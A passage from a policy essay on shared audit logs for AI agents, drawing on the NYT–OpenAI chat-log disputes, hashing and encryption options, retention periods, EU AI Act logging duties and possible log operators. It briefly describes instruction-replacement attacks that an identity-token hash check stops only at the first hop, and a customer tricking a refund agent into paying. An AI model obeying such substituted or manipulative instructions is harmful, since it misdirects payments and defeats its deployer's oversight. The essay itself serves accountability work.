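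The order doesn't explain the European exception, but the GDPR is a likely reason. Its exemption for legal duties covers duties under EU or member-state law, not an American court's orders. OpenAI would have had to rely on another ground, such as the exemption for legal claims. For more than four months, Europeans who deleted a chat could not count on OpenAI to erase it within 30 days.

### Twenty million conversations

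The publishers also wanted to read logs from before the order. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that this was a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers.

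OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people in a wiretapping case OpenAI had cited, because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their chats and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business.

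That reasoning would apply to most agent logs too. If the furniture shop joined a shared log, the operator would hold its customers' messages and keep them in the normal course of business. The operator could promise confidentiality, as DTCC does, but the promise would not bind a court.

Removing the identifying details caused a second dispute. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample, in which an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, an average of more than 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that some of their names and web addresses are still redacted in this version, which makes it harder to search for their articles. The same problem would arise with an agent log, because a program that removes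 names and account numbers may also remove the ones that show who received the money.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

### The dispute over missing logs

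The publishers asked for penalties again in July. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and destroyed nearly all its API logs. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and OpenAI replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

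These are one side's claims, and large parts of the motion are blacked out. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

The allegation most relevant to a shared log is that OpenAI could search its chat logs, despite telling the court otherwise. In 2025 OpenAI said that it had no way to search a large set of chats for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers say that a company witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs, and that by June 2023 it already had 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If they are right, the court and the publishers spent months designing a sample because they couldn't see what OpenAI had. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences over the evidence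 they say OpenAI withheld.

OpenAI now relies on the sample in its defence. In October its lawyers told the court that their expert had found only 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample. They argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, the kind most likely to contain their articles.

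The missing logs could matter even if OpenAI didn't intend to hide anything. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall deleted their chats more often than other users, the surviving logs would understate how often people used it that way. A company that lets users delete their chats can therefore end up with a skewed log without acting dishonestly, and its opponent has a reason to distrust that log.

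*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions in early November 2026. They have, however, obtained many of the logs. The victim of an agent's mistake might have more trouble getting logs, because agents mostly use the business services that the sample excluded. OpenAI has also told the publishers that it does not control the logs of its Enterprise customers, so the victim might have to identify the deployer and then ask it for them.

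### Storing hashes instead of content

The members of a shared log could reduce these risks by limiting how much readable text it holds. If the log held only salted hashes of the messages and instructions, neither a court nor a thief could get the text from the operator.

Hashes can still support useful checks. In Nguyen and Husain's system, an agent's identity token contains a hash of its approved instructions, so another organisation can check them for changes without reading them. In their simulation, the check raised the failure rate of attacks that replaced the instructions from 27% to 100%. The check ran only when a request first arrived, so an agent further down the chain could have been running altered instructions undetected.

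The payment company could use the same check to confirm that the shop's agent was running its approved instructions, but not that those instructions were sensible. Approved instructions that set the refund limit at $50,000 by mistake would pass.

The shop can also hash each field separately, using a different salt for each, and combine the hashes into one for the whole entry. To settle a dispute about the amount, it would reveal "$4,200" and that field's salt but keep the customer's message hidden. An investigator could then confirm that the amount belonged to the original entry. This technique is called selective disclosure.

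As with Sharif's log format, an investigator can use a hash only if someone has kept the original text. The investigator also could not search the log for every refund above $500, or for other customers affected by the same error.

### Encrypting fields for named readers

Encryption keeps the text in the log but limits who can read it. The shop's software would encrypt each field with a new key, then encrypt a copy of that key for each permitted reader. The shop and the payment company might be able to read the amount, while only the shop and an independent arbitrator could read the instructions.

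The arbitrator also needs to be able to read the shop's instructions. If only the shop could read them, it could refuse to decrypt them after a mistake, and the log would be no better than the shop's own files.

This method also offers a way to erase data. If every reader destroys its copy of the key, the message becomes unreadable in the operator's database and all its backups, while the hashes still verify. But nobody can be sure that a reader has not already saved the text.

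The shop has to choose who can read an entry before anyone knows what will go wrong. If the agent charged a stranger's card, neither the stranger nor the stranger's bank would have a key, so they would need the arbitrator to open the entry. The operator can't match or search fields it can't read. Keys could also be lost if the shop went bankrupt.

### Opening the log only after an incident

The members could keep the log's content encrypted until something went wrong, and split the key among several custodians so that no one organisation could open it alone. If any three of five custodians could rebuild the key, three could also conspire to read the log early, and the content would be permanently lost if three lost their parts.

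Someone would have to decide what counted as an incident. If the definition required a complaint, many errors would stay hidden, because the people they affect often don't notice. An investigator would also lose the chance to spot a pattern early. The same faulty agent might underpay ten customers by $40 each, and none of them might think it worth a complaint.

Supervised access is another way to limit what investigators take away. OpenAI first let the publishers inspect its training data only on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested the change that caused the loss and only needed to rerun its searches. A neutral operator would at least remove the suspicion that the company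 under investigation was interfering.

### How long to keep the content

Deleting content quickly is the cheapest protection, because a thief can't steal what no longer exists. It also destroys the evidence of any mistake that people discover late. The effect is easy to estimate if the chance of discovering a mistake is the same each day. If discovery takes *m* days on average and the log lasts *T* days, the share of mistakes discovered in time is:

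share = 1 − e^(−T/m)

| Retention | Share discovered in time, if the average is 60 days |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 95% |

The 60-day average is an assumption, but the false police tip in Philadelphia was discovered after about two months, and Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach after about three. A log kept for 30 days would have expired by then in both cases.

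Some fields could be kept longer than others. The amount, time and request code reveal little to the parties and could be kept for years, with the customer identified only by a code, as in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The messages and instructions could be deleted after 180 days unless someone raised a dispute.

A dispute should then stop deletion only for the entries it concerns. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no way to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' work, and four months later it had to preserve nearly everything. In a shared log, the payment company could ask for a hold on request K9, and the shop, the developer and the operator could each keep their records of that refund while everyone else's data expired on schedule.

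## Who would build it, pay for it and be made to take part

Rules on liability and privacy matter only if firms join the log. Swap dealers had good reasons to join the Trade Information Warehouse, but those reasons apply to only some of the parties to an agent's action. (The analysis of incentives and operators is original reasoning, except where it comes from a named source.)

### Why the dealers joined

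A dealer sells protection on some contracts and buys it on others, so it can't predict which side of the next dispute it will be on. If the record overstates the size of a contract and the company it covers defaults, the dealer loses money if it sold the protection and gains if it bought it. No dealer could therefore know in advance that a rule that the shared record prevails would favour it.

Mismatches also cost every dealer money. But a shared record saves work only on trades where both parties use it, so the benefit of joining depended on how many others had joined. As an invented example, suppose 14 equal dealers all trade with one another, membership costs $2 million a year, and each member saves $400,000 a year for every other dealer that joins.

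| Other dealers already in | Yearly saving | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$2.0 million |
| 5 | $2.0 million | $0 |
| 13 | $5.2 million | $3.2 million |

All 14 dealers would gain if everyone joined, but the first few would lose money until others followed. After the 2005 backlog, supervisors pressed the dealers to commit together, which removed the risk of going first. That was feasible because a few firms handled most of the trading. The dealers could then push their clients to follow, since a fund that wanted credit default swaps had few other places to buy them.

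### Why agents are different

The parties to an agent's action rarely switch roles. When a refund goes wrong, the customer or the shop usually asks for money, and the model developer is usually a possible defendant. A complete record would sometimes clear the developer, but on balance the developer has more to lose from a binding record than a dealer did.

A handful of developers supply the strongest models, and they could agree on a log format much as the 14 dealers agreed on their targets. But they have less power than the dealers had to make others take part. A business that dislikes the terms can run a downloadable model on its own machines, and a website owner may not know that agents use the site.

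For many tool providers, joining would simply cost money. A rough test is whether:

actions per year × share disputed × cost per dispute × share of that cost saved > yearly cost of joining

Suppose 0.5% of actions lead to a dispute, each dispute costs $25 to handle, and a shared record would save half of that. A payment company with 10 million agent payments a year would save $625,000, so joining would be worthwhile even if membership cost $200,000. A museum that sells 2,000 tickets a year to agents would save $125. If membership cost the museum $5,000, it would need to sell 80,000 tickets a year to agents to break even.

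| Party | What it could save | What it would bear |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Time spent answering customers' requests for logs; blame for other firms' errors | Evidence of its own model's errors |
| Large deployer | Staff time on disputes with many suppliers | Integration work; evidence of weak controls |
| Small deployer | Little, unless its software maker handles everything | Fees |
| Payment company | Handling of disputed payments | Storage, and support for members |
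| Small tool provider | Almost nothing | Integration work and fees |
| Affected person | Time and effort spent proving a mistake | Some loss of privacy |

The person affected by an agent's action may gain the most from a shared log, but has no say in its design and will probably never pay a fee. If only paying members design the log, it would tend to be more useful for disputes between firms than for complaints from customers.

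### How to make joining worthwhile

Regulators can make a record a condition of doing business. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to obtain a client company's Legal Entity Identifier before trading for it, so even companies that saw no benefit in an identifier had to get one.

Private firms can achieve something similar by changing who pays for losses. In October 2015 the main US card networks made shops without chip readers liable for fraud with counterfeit chip cards, but did not force any shop to buy a reader. Until then, the card's bank had usually paid for this fraud. A similar rule for agents could make a firm bear the loss from a disputed payment if it had failed to log its side. The rule would work only between firms that have contracts with the same network.

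Large customers have some power too. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy agents that don't report to a shared log. The maker would then have to build the connection once, and its smaller customers could use it at little extra cost.

Tool providers with nothing to gain from joining could still get a useful service without doing so. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so a website can verify that they came from the agent. The museum would only need to store the signed requests with its bookings, and could show them to an investigator if something went wrong.

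### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires some firms to keep logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The furniture shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Suppose instead that an employer uses an agent to screen applications. The Act calls the company that sells the screening system under its own name the "provider", which may not be the company that developed the underlying model. The employer is the deployer. Three articles set out their main logging duties:

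| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, as the maker of the system | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by facial recognition. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

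Providers (Article 19, on artificialintelligenceact.eu) and deployers (the European Commission's *Article 26*) must keep the logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Banks and other financial firms subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

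A company can have a retention policy and still be unable to produce a log. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In it, the EU attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

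Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the EU market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An agent's maker may update it every few weeks, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

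### Separate logs without a common version

Under Articles 12, 19 and 26, the provider and the employer could each keep a lawful log that contradicted the other's. None of the three articles requires them to use the same request codes, compare entries or decide which log prevails. For example, if the provider's log shows that the agent rejected an applicant at 10:04 and the employer's shows that a manager did, both firms have still kept their records as required.

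The Act does require one agreement, between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, they must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The agreement is meant to let the provider comply with the Act, not to settle disputes. But it could include terms on shared request codes and access to logs, so it's the most obvious place in the Act to attach a shared record.

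Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains why the agreement may be hard to reach. If the screening agent calls a model or a search engine over the internet, the provider typically cannot see the other company's logs. The search company may not know that a high-risk system uses its service, because the two connect only while the agent is running. The provider might have to sign contracts with companies it cannot identify.

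Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts instead. The provider would ask the company that supplied its agent software, which would ask the model developer. Suppliers would have duties only if they had a direct contract with the provider about that high-risk system. This would spare a search company thousands of vague requests, but it would also leave its log out of reach. If a false search result caused the agent to reject an applicant, the best evidence might be in that log.

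The research received support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and companies like these could benefit from narrow duties. Still, the concern about cost is reasonable, since a supplier with 10,000 customers can't investigate every request by hand. Schnurr also suggests giving highly sensitive information to a trusted third party, which could verify it without passing it on. The operator of a shared log could be that third party.

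### US financial record-keeping

Under SEC rules, a US broker must keep its business communications for at least three years and many of its account records for six. It must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that keeps an audit trail of every change.

These rules mostly apply to agents without mentioning them. The SEC and FINRA have no retention rules specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel thought existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak, which convened the panel, sells compliance software.

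If a broker's agent emails a customer about a trade, the broker should therefore keep the email. It's less clear what else the broker has to keep. In Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, a podcast discussion between three lawyers and an executive of the archiving company Smarsh, the lawyers' answer is that "it depends":

| What the AI does | Does the firm have to keep it? |
|---|---|
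| Chats with a customer | Yes, very probably, as a communication with the public |
| Produces evidence that the firm followed a compliance procedure | Probably |
| Writes a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere | Perhaps not |
| Works as an agent inside the firm | Unclear, and firms differ |

Diana says that many financial firms are accepting more risk than usual because their lawyers don't want to delay the use of AI. Some keep their exchanges with AI for longer in case a regulator asks for them, but in ordinary office storage rather than an unalterable archive.

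The rules apply to some outside companies. A firm that stores required records for a broker generally has to promise in writing to let the SEC examine them. However, the broker's duty covers its own business records, not its suppliers', so a model developer that only answers the agent's requests may delete its copy after 30 days, while the broker keeps the resulting email for three years. As in the EU, an investigator may find one good log and no second record to check it against.

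### Who has the job of connecting the logs

In May 2026 AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to discuss AI safety, and the resulting guidance on agents divides the work of keeping audit trails. The company that builds an agent should design the logging, covering inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own use and protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, the operator of the "orchestration layer" (the software that assigns tasks to the agents and passes messages between them) should keep their audit trails consistent across organisations.

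This is a sensible choice for the refund, because only the agent software's log connects all the other logs. But the shop or its supplier runs that software, and either may be to blame for the mistake. The operator would be connecting the evidence in a dispute it was party to.

There may also be no single orchestrator. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents may delegate to one another as equals and that chains of delegation can branch and merge. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent to collect an armchair, and the courier's agent hires a local driver through a third company's agent, each company runs its own orchestration software and none has authority over the others' logs. The guidance assigns the work without giving anyone the power to obtain the records.

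### Standards for identity and incidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the more basic problem of how to identify an agent and establish what it may do. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols and advance research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government.

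NIST also invited comments until April 2026 on a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents that use databases and other companies' services. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work is not binding but often influences supervisors and government purchasing. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) made NIST's case in August for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. A shared log could adopt the resulting identifiers, much as the swap market uses Legal Entity Identifiers, but it would still need an operator.

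Other US guidance covers what to do after an incident. NIST, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (a cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include collecting and keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. If OpenAI had followed the last two promptly, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach before September.

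The guidance counts an event as an incident only if the agent took significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and those actions compromised the operator's policies or controls. If a customer tricked the refund agent into paying $4,200, the payment would not count, because the customer would be an attacker. Firms couldn't rely on this definition to decide which entries in a shared log to open, since they often won't know who instructed the agent until they have compared their records.

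The Agentic AI Foundation could help with the format. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025 to host the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic had donated, and tools from OpenAI and the payments company Block. If the protocol's maintainers required a request code that both sides must log, developers could add the feature to agent software everywhere. But the foundation could not make the museum keep the code for six months, and it does not hold the messages agents exchange.

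### Possible operators

| Operator | Independence | Cost | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-owned utility, like DTCC | Good between members, weaker towards outsiders | Members share it | Often the only supplier, but its users have a say in fees |
| Standards body | Good, though large companies can dominate | Low if it only writes the rules | Low, since anyone can adopt its format |
| Public agency | Independent of the firms, but gives the state more access to data | Taxpayers or a levy | Can make joining compulsory |
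| Commercial vendor | Depends on who pays it | Investors can fund the start, and customers pay later | High once leaving becomes difficult |
| Insurer | Weak, because it may have to pay claims | Premiums can cover it | High if firms need the insurance |

A user-owned utility would most resemble the warehouse, but its ownership would be harder to arrange. If model developers supplied most of the money and held most of the votes, deployers might reasonably doubt the utility's neutrality. The owners could limit each group to a third of the votes and reserve some board seats for consumer organisations.

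A commercial vendor could probably start soonest, but it could raise its prices once thousands of firms have connected their software. The members' contract should therefore let them move their records to another operator in a common format, with the signatures intact.

An insurer has a good reason to want accurate logs, because it has to measure a risk to price it. But it shouldn't control the evidence for claims against itself, so a body that all insurers fund would be a better choice to keep the logs. In the UK, every motor insurer must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which runs a central database of insured vehicles and compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. A similar body for agents could protect outsiders better than a log alone. For example, it could pay a stranger whose card an agent charged by mistake, then recover the money from the responsible firm.

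It may be best to have one body set the rules and several others run the service, as the Legal Entity Identifier system does. Under the oversight of public authorities, a non-profit foundation sets the rules and accredits competing organisations to issue the codes. For agents, a foundation could define the entries and accredit several operators. Competition would restrain fees, but when the shop and the payment company used different operators, those operators would have to match entries with each other, as EU trade repositories do.

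The fees need not be high if the log records only the more important actions. The earlier estimate was that 200,000 actions a day, or about 73 million a year, were worth over $100 or hard to undo. If an operator cost $10 million a year to run, it would need to charge about 14 cents per action. The payment company could collect this fee with its existing charges. Those who decide what to record should also pay a share of the cost, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Consolidated Audit Trail's funding.

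### Starting with payments

The payments industry comes closest to the conditions that the swap dealers had. A few card networks link most shops, payment companies and banks by contract, and they already have rules for disputed charges. They can also set terms, since few shops can afford to refuse cards.

A first version could leave out the model developer. The card network would require each agent payment or refund to carry a request code and an identifier for the deployer. The shop's software and the payment company would each submit the code, time, amount and account. The objection deadline suggested earlier could settle entries that only one firm submitted. Model developers could join later, when large deployers began asking for a third copy of the amount.

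The first year would produce evidence, which nobody has now, on how often the two versions differ, how many mismatches a person has to resolve and whether disputes become cheaper. If the savings were small even for payments, there would be little reason to extend the log to actions that are harder to match.

Success with a payments log would be less conclusive, because firms already keep good payment records and have a strong interest in getting them right. Such a log would not have covered the Medicare breach, the false police tip or the deleted database, which all involved other kinds of action.
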